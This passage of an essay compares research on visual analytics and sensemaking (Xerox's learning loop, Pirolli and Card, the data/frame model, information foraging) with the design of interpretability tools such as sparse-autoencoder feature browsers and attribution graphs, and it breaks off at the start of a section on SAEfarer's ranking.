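# Lessons from visual analytics and sensemaking research for interpretability interfaces

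## What visual analytics studies and what a feature browser shows

Visual analytics is the study and design of interactive visual tools that help people reason about large or complex data. Interpretability is the effort to find out what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The two fields developed separately, but both now involve a person at a screen looking for the few items that matter among far more than anyone could read. In visual analytics, the items might be phone records or news reports. In interpretability, they are often features, the units into which researchers break down a model's internal states. A feature browser is an interface for searching, ranking and inspecting these features. Researchers have spent decades watching analysts do this kind of work and recording where they go wrong. How much of that research applies to feature browsers depends on how similar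 the two situations are.

### Where visual analytics came from

The term "visual analytics" dates from the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center, which convened a panel of researchers for two three-day workshops. Instructors spent about half of that time explaining what analysts and emergency responders need. The resulting research agenda, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, came out in 2005 and defined the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". It describes an analyst piecing together immigration records, travel patterns and telephone calls, a mass of data in which the relevant content "exists in a few nuggets".

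Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, defined the field more tightly as the combination of automated analysis and interactive visualisation to understand very large and complex data sets and make decisions based on them. The automated analysis separates the field from ordinary information visualisation. Designers are supposed to pick the best algorithm for the task, work out where automation stops being reliable, and build the interface for the rest. A slightly later paper with the same main title, by Keim, Mansmann and Thomas, gives an example of each extreme. Credit card approval suits an algorithm because a program can score the candidate answers, while searching satellite photographs for Steve Fossett's lost aeroplane was better done by people. Visual analytics is meant for problems in between, where the question is too vague to hand to an algorithm and there is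 too much data to read.

The field also has roots in statistics. *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022) traces exploratory data analysis to a 1962 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who later wrote the standard book on it. Tukey called the activity "detective work" and wanted analysts to be "willing to err moderately often", so that thin evidence would more often suggest the right answer. Exploratory analysis looks for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, so it will turn up some that are not there. To catch these, analysts need confirmatory analysis, which tests a stated hypothesis on evidence that played no part in forming it. Tukey also influenced software such as XGobi, written at Bell Labs, which linked several plots of the same data so that marking points in one highlighted them in the others. Many current feature browsers work this way.

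Visual analytics researchers most often evaluate their systems with case studies. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three major conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies in their evaluation, about 32% used interviews, and fewer than 7% ran an experiment. A case study follows someone through a real analysis, so it can show that the tool is usable for the job but not that the tool caused the result. Interviews collect opinions. An experiment can establish cause by comparing how people perform the same task with different tools. But real analysis has vague goals and people approach it in different ways, so researchers have to narrow the task to control the experiment. As a compromise, Zhang suggests testing a system's core components one at a time.

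The samples are small too. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization*, a 2026 survey, found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants; two earlier surveys it cites had medians of 9 and 13. A study with a dozen participants can detect a large effect but will usually miss a modest one. The best-supported findings therefore tend to concern small parts of an analysis, such as reading a scatterplot, and much less is certain about whole investigations.

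### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose activation may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Usually, though, no single number in the vector represents "pet". One explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As Google PAIR describes it, the model may represent more concepts than the activation has numbers, in which case concepts have to share numbers.

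A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate concepts that share the same neurons in a model. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at once. The idea comes from work on sparse coding, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the 1990s.

A small example makes the arithmetic plain. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Its activation for each token is a list of 768 numbers. Their SAE has a dictionary of 6,144 entries, eight times as many, and each entry is itself a direction in the 768-dimensional space. For a given token, the SAE's first half (the encoder) computes a strength for every entry, keeps eight and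 sets the rest to zero. The second half (the decoder) multiplies each surviving direction *d* by its strength *a* and adds them up:

activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*₈*d*₈

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adjusts its encoder and decoder to reduce the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction. One way to keep the reconstruction to a few terms is to cap the number of active entries, for example at eight. The SAEs in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread instead use a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active entries. Either way, the reconstruction is approximate and loses some of the original activation.

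So 768 numbers that mean nothing individually become eight of the dictionary's 6,144 entries, each with a strength. In a feature browser, a feature is one of these dictionary directions, and its activation on a token is its strength there. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries and includes no measure of meaning. Researchers hope that the features will match concepts, and they inspect them to find out. In the news model, one feature responded to sports statistics, another to the Nintendo Wii and DS, and another to discussion of hostages. Kerrigan and colleagues also show some features that they call "spurious or difficult to interpret".

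### One feature page

Feature browsers give each feature its own page. Feature 26625 of one SAE on Neuronpedia, the main public browser, is a fairly typical example. Its page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of text. The feature's activation density is 0.041%, which means it is active on about one token in 2,400. That is about 1,300 tokens in the sample, more than anyone is going to read in context.

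People first read the top-activating examples, the snippets on which a feature responds most strongly. SAEfarer, the browser that Kerrigan and colleagues built for their news model, draws a coloured line under each token to show how strongly the feature responds there. The five doctoral students who tried it commonly asked to see the whole article, because a snippet often held too little context to explain the response.

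A feature browser usually shows an activation histogram next to the examples, a bar chart of how often the feature responds at each strength. The histogram shows how much of the feature's activity the top examples leave out. For one feature in SAEfarer, the top examples are nearly all about nuclear weapons, but the snippets at weaker activations are about international conflict in general, such as troops sent to Afghanistan, a threat from Pakistan, and a prime minister's plans.

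The next item is the automatic label, a short description that a language model writes from examples of the feature's activation. Labelling is automated because, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out, an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. The labelling model may receive little information. Under Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* recipe, for example, it receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token where the feature activates most strongly, and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes.

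A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the browser lists the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises or lowers. GPT-4o mini labeled feature 26625 "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". The promoted tokens are "typical", "example", "sample" and the Turkish word for "example", which do not obviously fit that label. Perhaps the feature responds to software documentation at points where an example is coming, in which case the label and the list each describe part of what it does. Or the label may describe the topic of the snippets but not the feature's function. The label and the token list are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

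Neuronpedia ranks related features by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two features can have high cosine similarity without ever being active on the same text. SAEfarer's users also asked for groups of features that activate together.

A text box lets users try their own sentences, and the browser runs the model and displays the feature's strength on each token. Neuronpedia's launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, justifies the box by saying that top examples "can be misleading". However, Kerrigan and colleagues note that a snippet pasted from the examples may not reproduce the original activation, because the rest of the article is no longer there to influence it.

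The last component is a steering control, which is a separate tool on Neuronpedia. It changes the model's activations along a feature's direction while the model writes, by an amount the user sets. The user can use steering to find out how the feature affects the output, whereas the examples, histogram and text box show what activates it.

### The browsers and their size

Feature pages look alike because they derive from the same tool. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers built what Kerrigan and colleagues believe was the first tool for ranking and exploring SAE features. Callum McDougall reproduced it as open-source software, and Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia put the result on a public website. As of late 2026, the site's search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors. A researcher who spent one minute on each, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about four centuries.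 The site lists about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and hosts SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, academics and individuals.

Neuronpedia users can now browse more than SAE features. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026 and more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, earlier that year.

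Several research browsers start from the user's question instead of from a list:

| Browser | Where the user starts |
|---|---|
| ConceptViz | A concept in plain words, which the tool matches against feature labels and pins on a map |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | A set of words in categories, such as foods and animals, whose features the tool draws as a network |
| Concept Explorer | A broad overview of the whole feature set, which the user narrows step by step |
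| SAEfarer | A kind of mistake, such as science articles that the model files under Business |

The papers behind these tools describe a common problem of scale. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), which introduced SAE Semantic Explorer, calls full exploration "computationally and cognitively intractable". *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), which introduced Concept Explorer, argues that ranking and similarity search do little to help users find rare or isolated features. *ConceptViz* (2025) adds an earlier step, helping users choose which SAE to search. Browsers can also disappear. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released an interactive map of features from Llama 3.3 70B, but its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* has carried a notice since February 2026 that the demo interface is deprecated.

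### Features as data, researchers as analysts

The natural analogy treats a feature as a data item, like a phone record, and the researcher as the analyst. It fits well in the respects that matter most in visual analytics. There are too many items, most of them are irrelevant to the question, and nobody can write a formula for which ones are interesting. Feature browsers also follow the maxim that Keim, Mansmann and Thomas proposed for the field: "Analyze first, show the important, zoom, filter and analyze further, details on demand". If the analogy holds, research on the sensemaking loop, the cycle in which analysts gather material, organise it and draw conclusions, should also apply to people browsing features.

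The comparison is weaker, though, when it comes to what the items are. A phone call took place whether or not an analyst's software recorded it, but feature 26625 exists because somebody trained an SAE with a chosen dictionary size and degree of sparsity. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features and instability across random seeds among the known failings of SAEs, so a second training run on the same model can produce a different set of items. One of SAEfarer's testers liked the tool but said it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". A researcher who searches for a deception feature and finds none has learned something about the dictionary, but perhaps nothing about the model. Visual analytics has a similar problem, since its analysts also work with cleaned data and machine-extracted topics, but they can normally go back to the documents. A researcher checking a feature can go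 back only to the activations, which nobody could read to begin with.

The other difference favours the interpretability researcher, who can feed the model new text, or change an activation and see whether the output changes. An intelligence analyst cannot rerun a plot with one conspirator removed. The ability to experiment matters because much of what a browser displays is correlation. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that SAEfarer's rankings identify features that accompany the model's errors, without proving that those features cause them. Studies of analysts who could not run experiments may therefore make feature browsing look riskier than it has to be, at least for researchers who do run them. Each experiment takes time, however, and with 50 million candidate features, somebody still has to choose which to test.

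## How analysts get from raw data to a conclusion

Besides choosing which feature to test, the researcher has to decide what to note about each feature, how to arrange the notes, and when the arrangement counts as an explanation. Studies of people doing this kind of sensemaking have produced three models, which differ on what drives the work. That difference matters to anyone designing a tool for it.

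### Finding a representation that fits

In the summer of 1989, a team at Xerox set out to write a general training course on laser printing that covered 21 printers. Each printer came with 10 to 20 documents of 30 to 300 pages, and almost none had a useful index. To find out what the printers had in common, the team designed a form with slots for details such as a part's function and the ways it fails.

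*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) describes four versions of the form for describing printers. The first left out too much about how printers work. The second had more slots but could not describe a part made of smaller parts. The third could, but two people might reasonably fill it in quite differently for the same printer. The fourth fixed that, and three groups then spent five months filling it in, each covering about 190 pages a day. A program grouped similar entries into clusters, which became the basis for the concepts in the course.

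Russell and colleagues generalised this into a "learning loop". People search for a representation, such as a form, a table or an outline, and fill it with data. Some data don't fit and some slots stay empty, and people change the representation in response to this "residue". Once the representation fits well enough, they use the filled-in version for the task.

In this model, cost drives the loop:

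total cost = finding a representation + finding the data + filling in the representation + doing the task

People change a representation when the change lowers the total, or buys a better result for the same money. Clustering shows how. In its simplest form, the distance between two printer parts is a weighted sum of their differences, slot by slot:

*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

A bad choice of weights can put nearly everything into one cluster, so somebody has to adjust the weights and start again. Doing this by hand is too much work to repeat often. With the data in a uniform format, a computer could do it, and the course designers compared two to three times as many properties as before. They also estimated that a tool for ordering topics let them try about ten times as many course outlines.

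However, reading the manuals and encoding their contents in this format took more than 75% of the project's time. Russell and colleagues conclude that faster document search alone may help very little with work like this. They also point out that structure is worth the effort only if there is enough time; with a short deadline, people get further working by hand.

The evidence is a set of case studies. Besides the printer course, the paper describes a group assessing a new technology, students planning algebra lessons, and a business analyst who wrote newsletters. Russell and colleagues found the same loop in these and every other case they examined. This is limited support for the loop, because it is hard to imagine a long analysis in which nobody looked for a way to organise the material and then revised it. The claim about effort is more specific, but the 75% figure comes from a single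 project.

### Two loops, from sources to a report

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card worked with Russell on the Xerox study. In 2005 they published a model of intelligence analysis that became, according to Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, one of the most widely used in visual analytics. It follows information as it changes form:

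1. The analyst searches outside sources and keeps whatever might matter in a pile, the "shoebox".
2. Reading through the pile, the analyst extracts the relevant pieces into an evidence file.
3. The analyst arranges the evidence in a schema, such as a timeline or a table.
4. From the schema the analyst builds a case for one or more hypotheses.
5. The analyst turns the best-supported hypothesis into a report or briefing.

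Analysts find and extract information in the foraging loop, then arrange it and develop an explanation in the sensemaking loop. Each step adds structure and takes more effort than the one before. Analysts can also go backwards, for example when testing a new hypothesis requires evidence they haven't collected.

*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes interviews behind this account with ten military analysts, who had an average of ten years' experience. The first six had mostly done short-range work, such as tracking what might affect a battle group within the next day, but the researchers wanted to build tools for long-range questions. They therefore recruited four more analysts who had worked on such questions and asked each of them to reconstruct one past analysis step by step along a timeline. One participant had assessed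 whether President Estrada of the Philippines would stay in office, and had found 80% of the necessary information in open sources.

The interviews recorded what analysts remembered of their work, and people who describe a finished project tend to leave out the false starts. Pirolli calls the diagram "notional", which seems accurate.

### Data and frames

Gary Klein's research group, working for the US Army, rejected the idea of stages. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) set out the data/frame model in *FOCUS*. A frame is the account a person uses to explain a situation, such as a story, a map or a diagram. One or two early facts suggest a frame, which then determines what the person looks for and what seems relevant. Sieck and colleagues deny that there is any raw data that exists before interpretation, since people use a frame to pick out and define each piece of data.

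The model has six activities, in no fixed order. People elaborate a frame by adding detail, and question it when something unexpected turns up. They may preserve it by explaining the surprise away, or compare it with a rival. If the frame fails, they replace it, or look for a new one if they have no replacement. Getting lost in a car illustrates this, and the researchers collected 14 such incidents from their own colleagues. A driver who has taken a wrong turn can spend some time explaining away the missing landmarks.

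For a more controlled test, the group wrote fictional sets of 11 to 17 situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. Twelve Army information specialists, six experts and six novices, read the reports one at a time and said what they thought was going on. In one set, refugees were moving into camps for the winter, an unsolved sewage problem led to cholera, and some refugees carried it to a second camp. Both experts and novices looked for connections among all the messages, including irrelevant ones the researchers had mixed in. The experts made more connections but were also more likely to question the quality of the data.

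A later analysis of 11 participants counted what kinds of remark they made while working out the situation:

| Activity | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating a frame | 61% | 64% |
| Questioning it | 37% | 32% |
| Comparing interpretations | 2% | 5% |

The participants hardly ever volunteered that the same reports might have two explanations, and experience made no statistically significant difference to this. However, the group was small, and people may consider alternatives without mentioning them.

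Sieck and colleagues disagree with Pirolli and Card most clearly about evidence. Pirolli and Card's analyst fills an evidence file and then arranges it, although they also allow for hypotheses guiding the search. If Sieck and colleagues are right, an explanation shapes what goes into the file from the start. Someone reading a feature page would then get a concept from the first few snippets and interpret the rest in light of it, so adding more snippets might do little to correct a bad first guess.

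The data/frame model also differs, less obviously, from Russell and colleagues' cost model. Residue and surprise are much the same thing, but in the cost model people change a representation when the change is worth it. The data/frame model allows for people who keep a bad frame because they can always explain away the next problem. None of these studies tested the models against each other, and the models may suit different work, since a team filling in forms for five months will notice an empty slot more easily than a driver will notice a missing church.

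### Watching analysts work

Observing analysts at work is a way to check all this, but access is difficult because real intelligence work is secret. For *Exploring the Analytical Processes of Intelligence Analysts* (2009), Chin, Kuchar and Wolf therefore gave five professional analysts a fictional case file on an extremist group. The analysts had two weeks to assess the threat and spent four to eight hours on it.

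The analysts received the documents electronically, but all of them printed them. One sat on her office floor with the papers in a circle around her. Another made five copies of each document so she could file them under different kinds of relationship. A third sorted the documents by importance and pasted the key facts into a spreadsheet, adding columns as categories emerged. He deleted facts that seemed irrelevant, but saved 18 versions of the file and sometimes went back to an old one because new information had made a deleted fact matter again.

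The spreadsheet is a good example of the learning loop. It also supports Sieck and colleagues on evidence, since what counted as a relevant fact kept changing with the analyst's account of the case. The five did not agree on relevance either. The file included some information about the cheese market, which three of them considered important and two did not. (The case had no correct solution, so there is no saying who was right.)

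The analysts also differed on method. One used the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each explanation. Another thought it wrong to begin with hypotheses, and warned against "taking one's favorite hypothesis and making the data fit it". The analysts said that when time was short, they often stopped being systematic and did much of the analysis in their heads without writing down intermediate findings.

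In a longer study, Kang and Stasko followed three teams of student analysts at Mercyhurst College, 14 people in all, through ten-week projects for real clients. The students were close to graduating, and most already had job offers. One team studied the future of online degrees, another looked for companies and technologies that might displace the intelligence agencies' own products, and the third studied insider threats at a defence department.

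The teams did hardly any of their work in order. They started with a map of the concepts they needed to research, but the online-degrees team was still revising its map in the seventh week. Collection continued until the ninth week. Someone added a new source ten days before the deadline, and a finished piece of analysis was discarded when new information contradicted it. At any moment, a team might have a polished report on one subtopic and a pile of unread documents on another.

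Kang and Stasko conclude that Pirolli and Card's model describes how information changes form, but not how analysts work. They think the model has led designers to build tools for single stages that do not fit together. This seems fair as a criticism of the tools, but it is a little harsh on the model, which has arrows going both ways and which Pirolli and Card offered as a starting point.

Each team ran its project through a wiki, where it kept the client's question, discussed drafts and published the final report. The teams also used mind-mapping software, a reference manager and spreadsheets. Their finished wikis had 37, 111 and 48 pages. Pages averaged about 30 edits each, and the teams had deleted more than a third of the pages they created. They valued being able to reorganise everything late in the project and see what everyone else was doing. One analyst told the researchers that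 wikis sped up the team as a whole rather than the analyst's own work.

The wiki was less useful for the two teams that scored their material in a spreadsheet, one of which graded 180 people, companies and technologies. It also did not solve the problem of remembering the reasons for a conclusion. Two teams found writing up the hardest part of the project because they had to go back through their sources to find those reasons. One analyst admitted that the team had "pretty much got rid of" re-evaluating its hypothesis for lack of time.

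The students were not professionals, and the researchers acted as the client for one team. Chin and colleagues studied professionals, but used an invented case. It is encouraging that studies with such different weaknesses agree as much as they do, especially about what happens when analysts run out of time.

### One attribution graph, stage by stage

In interpretability, working with attribution graphs looks a lot like building a case from evidence. An attribution graph shows which features influence which others on the way to one output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for making these graphs, and people can also use it through Neuronpedia without writing code.

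One example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, completes with "Austin". The question is whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

The features in the graph come from transcoders, close relatives of the SAE. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder takes the input to one of the model's processing blocks and predicts the block's output, so its features stand in for the computation that the block performs. circuit-tracer runs the prompt, finds the active features and calculates how much each contributes directly to every later one. To make this exact for the prompt, it holds some of the model's behaviour fixed, including the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between tokens. Apart from a constant, the input to a feature is then a plain sum:

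input to a feature = contributions from the prompt's tokens + contributions from earlier features + contributions from errors

The errors are whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and they appear in the graph as nodes of their own.

**Pruning.** The full graph is too dense to read, so the user chooses how much of the total influence to keep and the program removes the weakest nodes and connections. The sample code sets the thresholds at 80% for nodes and 95% for connections. This is the shoebox stage, and it now takes the user almost no effort, whereas Chin's analysts had to read the whole case file to decide what to set aside. The user does not see what the program removed, but can change the threshold and look again.

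To label a feature, the user clicks on it, reads its top-activating examples, the tokens it promotes, and the nodes that most affect it or that it most affects, and then types in a label. Neuronpedia's version also supplies automatic labels, which save time but amount to another analyst's conclusion. One analyst in Chin and colleagues' study refused to rely on anyone else's analysis without looking at the source. The interface makes this kind of checking easy because the examples are one click from the label, which would also have helped Kang and Stasko's teams.

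**Grouping.** Users can pin the nodes that seem important and combine similar ones into a "supernode". The graph that Hanna and colleagues shared for the Dallas prompt has 26 pinned nodes. Nineteen of them are features in five groups: six in "Texas", five in "capital", four for capital cities, two in "state" and two for prepositions before place names. These groups are the schema. Grouping also involves judgement. One feature in the "Texas" group, active at the word "Dallas", is also pinned at the next word, where it belongs to no group. There may be a good reason, but the saved graph does not record one.

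**Forming a hypothesis.** The groups suggest a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but in this case the hypothesis came first. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported the same chain in other models, and Hanna and colleagues were checking that their library could reproduce it. In their other example, a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, they describe finding "the expected nodes". In the data/frame model's terms, they started with a frame and elaborated it. Their examples are good evidence that the tool works, but don't show how well someone would do with an unfamiliar graph and no idea what to expect.

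They then tested the chain with an intervention, a deliberate change to the features while the model runs. Suppressing the Texas features and boosting California ones changed the model's most likely answer from Austin to Sacramento.

### What the tools leave to notebooks and memory

In terms of the Xerox equation, a user of circuit-tracer does not have to invent a representation, because the graph comes ready-made, and pruning makes the relevant features easy to find. The user still has to fill in the labels and groups, which Hanna and colleagues call "highly manual". They give no timings, but the same kind of work took up most of the printer project, and each graph covers only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from several prompts into one account of how the model does a task.

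A ready-made representation is harder for the analyst to change. The Xerox team could redesign its representation when the data did not fit, whereas someone using circuit-tracer can regroup the nodes but cannot add a new kind of node from the interface. When much of the influence comes from error nodes, the user can see that something is missing. But because the calculation holds the attention pattern fixed, the graph often leaves out features that helped determine where the model attended, and nothing marks the gap. Researchers have started to extend the graphs to cover attention, which amounts to a representation shift made by the toolmakers instead of the analyst.

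The interface is at its weakest once there is a hypothesis to argue about. Suppose that the model has simply learned to answer "Austin" when "Dallas" and "capital" occur together, and that the Texas features are active but make no difference. An analyst using competing hypotheses might draw up a table like this:

| Observation | Dallas → Texas → Austin | Dallas → Austin directly |
|---|---|---|
| Texas features are active at "Dallas" | Supports | Also compatible |
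| The graph has Texas features on a path to "Austin" | Supports | Counts against, unless both routes exist |
| Swapping Texas features for California ones gives "Sacramento" | Supports | Counts against |

The first row does not help to choose between the explanations, which is easy to miss when only one of them is on the screen. The circuit-tracer interface, as Hanna and colleagues describe it in 2025, has pins, labels and groups, but no place for a table like this, for evidence against a hypothesis, or for labels the user considered and rejected. A graph's web address stores the whole circuit, so a user could save the address at every stage, much as Chin's analyst saved his 18 spreadsheets, and could make a separate graph for each hypothesis. They would still need a notebook to record why they preferred one hypothesis.

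Adding the table would be easy, but it is less certain that people would think better with it. Pirolli's group built a program for the analysis of competing hypotheses and tried it in an intelligence class. People using the program considered no more evidence and came up with no more hypotheses than people who used the method by hand. Some related studies had more positive results for the method's effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But somebody has to fill in every cell, and the online-degrees team at Mercyhurst, which knew the method well, used it for only a few topics.

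## Choosing which features to look at

A researcher has to find a feature before weighing explanations of it, and which features they find depends mostly on the search results and the sort order.

### Foraging for information

Information foraging theory is an attempt to work out how people should spend their time when there is too much to read. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995), published ten years before the same pair's model of intelligence analysis, took the mathematics from biologists who study how animals feed. Food tends to grow in patches, so an animal spends part of its time travelling between patches and the rest eating. Useful information is patchy too, so people have to decide which databases or lists of search results to visit and how long to stay.

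Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, sets out the central formula:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value of what a person finds, T_between is the time spent moving between patches, and T_within is the time spent working through them. R is the rate of gain, which the person tries to maximize.

In a feature browser, a patch might be one list of search results. Suppose a researcher takes one minute to write a query and nine minutes to read the results, and finds two useful features. R, the number of useful features found per minute, is then 2/10, or 0.2. Cutting the query time to zero would raise R only to 2/9, or 0.22. If a better sort order instead put both features in the first three minutes of reading, and the researcher then moved on, R would be 2/(1 + 3), or 0.5.

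The best time for a researcher to leave a patch is when another minute there would yield less than the average minute of foraging, including travel. An unsorted list never reaches that point, because a useful item is as likely to be at the bottom as at the top. In a list sorted by relevance, the yield falls as the researcher reads down, so it is better to leave early. Pirolli and Card used this argument to recommend sorting the document titles in Scatter/Gather. This Xerox program divided a large collection into groups of similar documents, let the user pick some groups, and divided those again.

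People use a cruder rule to decide when to stop. Bryant describes an experiment in which participants seemed to give a task a certain amount of time and add a little more after each success. Someone who reads a feature list this way will give up after several uninteresting pages in a row, even if the next ones are good.

In the same theory, whether a kind of item is worth reading depends on its value per minute of reading, not on how common it is. If features that respond only to punctuation are not worth opening, that remains true even when they make up half the dictionary.

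G is the weak point in the formula. Bryant acknowledges that intelligence analysis has no objective standard for the value of a piece of information, and interpretability has none for the value of a feature. A feature that explains a model's mistake may be more valuable than fifty others, but the researcher learns this only after reading it. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of the same list than for predicting how much anyone will learn.

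### Judging a feature before opening it

People can skip punctuation features only if they can recognise them without opening them. Pirolli calls the cues they use "information scent". On the web, these cues are the words of a link and the snippet under it. In a feature list, people rely mainly on the label, along with whatever else fits in the row, such as a thumbnail of the activation histogram.

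Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, tested whether such cues predict what people choose. The data were 151 choices by eight Scatter/Gather users searching a collection of 742,833 documents for set topics. Each group of documents had a summary of a few lines, made up of frequent words and typical titles. Counting the words that a summary shared with the topic description predicted choices much better than chance. However, 56% of the groups shared no words with the topic, and the count could not distinguish among them. Two other measures, based on which words tend to occur near each other, could still rank these groups. A feature search has the same problem when someone types "deception" and the label is "characters hiding their motives".

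Pirolli also found that people were choosier when the groups on the screen were better overall. That would mean a feature's chance of being clicked depends on the other features in the list. But Pirolli measured choosiness by the score of the best group the user rejected, and overall quality by the average score on the same screen, so the two would rise together to some extent anyway.

Misleading cues can make a search much longer. Bryant reproduces a hypothetical example in which a person follows links towards a page several steps away. If cues mislead no more than 10% of the time, distance adds little to the number of pages the person has to view. Above 10%, the number climbs steeply. The exact threshold depends on the invented network, but the reason a threshold exists is general. If every page has ten bad links, and each has a 10% chance of looking good, each page leads to one false trail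 on average, and the page at the end of that trail leads to another. False trails multiply if the chance is 20%, whereas most soon die out if it is 5%.

In a flat list of features, a wrong label does little harm because the researcher wastes only one page view before going back to the list. The harm grows when people move from one feature to its relatives, and then to theirs. In either case, a label too vague to attract a click may be worse, because the researcher skips a useful feature and has no way of noticing.

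Small charts can supplement the words. *Scented Widgets* (Willett, Heer and Agrawala, 2007) puts them inside ordinary controls such as sliders and menus. In the best case, people exploring unfamiliar data in a controlled experiment made twice as many unique discoveries when the controls showed where other users had been. A feature browser could show how many people had opened each feature. This would probably help newcomers, but it might also send everyone to the same few hundred features.

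### Overview first or search first

Most advice on the order of these steps goes back to Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996), which proposed the rule "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". His only evidence was his own design work, where he had rediscovered the rule in ten projects. As an exception, he mentions that a visitor who knows the name New Orleans, but not where the city is, may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map.

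The rule is hard to apply to a million features. Shneiderman expects details to be easy to browse once a few dozen items remain, and gives 3 to 30 as the usual range of magnification between an overview and a detail view. If each zoom divides the number of features by 30, three zooms leave 37. If each divides it by 3, nine zooms leave about 50. Either way, the user has to choose where to zoom, and has the least information when making the first choice. With 30-fold zooms, a few words have to summarise the roughly 33,000 features in each region of the first screen.

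In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009), Frank van Ham and Adam Perer argued that many people exploring a huge network don't care about its overall shape. A fraud analyst, for example, wants to know what connects to one bank account. Van Ham and Perer suggested letting the user search for a starting point. The program then draws the most interesting items around it, and the user expands the picture in whatever direction looks promising.

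The program needs some way to decide what is interesting. For each item it adds up three terms:

interest = general importance + match with the search + closeness to the starting point

The program builds the picture outwards, always adding the highest-scoring neighbour, so it would still fail to reach an important item behind a row of low-scoring ones. Van Ham and Perer therefore give each item either its own score or a fraction of its best neighbour's, whichever is higher. If the fraction is one half, an item that scores 0.1 on its own but sits next to one that scores 0.8 gets 0.4, which makes the program more likely to add it and then reach the important item.

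They tried this on more than 300,000 US federal court cases with 3.3 million citations between them. In one trial, they searched for "religion AND discrimination" and started from a 1980 case about the Texas barbers' board, which had 2,345 cases within two citations of it. The program showed far fewer cases, including *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, an early and important ruling on employment discrimination that the starting case did not cite and that did not match the search. In another trial, a case that matched "evolution" was seven citations away from any of the cases about Darwin, because it concerned the evolution of common law.

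These are good demonstrations, but van Ham and Perer describe them as anecdotal, and neither researcher was a legal expert. They also report that some procedural rulings with thousands of citations kept appearing where they were of little legal interest, so the program stopped giving extra credit for citations beyond 1,600. Features that are active on nearly every text would cause a similar problem in a feature browser.

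There is an experiment on a closely related question. Pirolli, Schank and colleagues (1996), in *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection*, gave eight people Scatter/Gather, which starts from an overview, and eight people a plain word search. Both groups looked for documents on the same topics:

| | Overview | Word search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents saved per topic | 5.44 | 10.40 |
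| Searches that ended with nothing saved | 13 of 48 | None |
| Share of general topics in users' diagrams of the collection | 52% | 31% |

The overview group was also slower. Half of its members had an extra rating task, but even the other half, who were told to hurry, took about twice as long as the people using word search. But the overview group learned more about what was in the collection. When asked afterwards to write search terms for a topic, its members produced more words that were not in the topic description. Their diagrams of the collection resembled one another more. Pirolli and colleagues conclude that the two methods should be used together, so that people can learn from the overview what to search for.

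The groups were small, and a task with a set topic suits a search box. Still, the collection was about as large as a big SAE dictionary, and the number of documents found differed nearly twofold. For a dictionary of a million features, starting with search is the better default. Most researchers arrive with a concept, a prompt or a mistake they want to explain, and can start from that. The overview is for people who don't yet know what the dictionary contains or what words the labels use. SAE Semantic Explorer, with its starting set of words, is closer to van Ham and Perer's approach than to Shneiderman's.

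Court cases already contain the citations that link them, but links between features have to come from a measure such as cosine similarity or how often two features are active together. A feature's neighbours therefore depend on which measure is used.

### How SAEfarer ranks features

SAEfarer has a third way in, which is to sort the features by how they relate to the classifier's mistakes.

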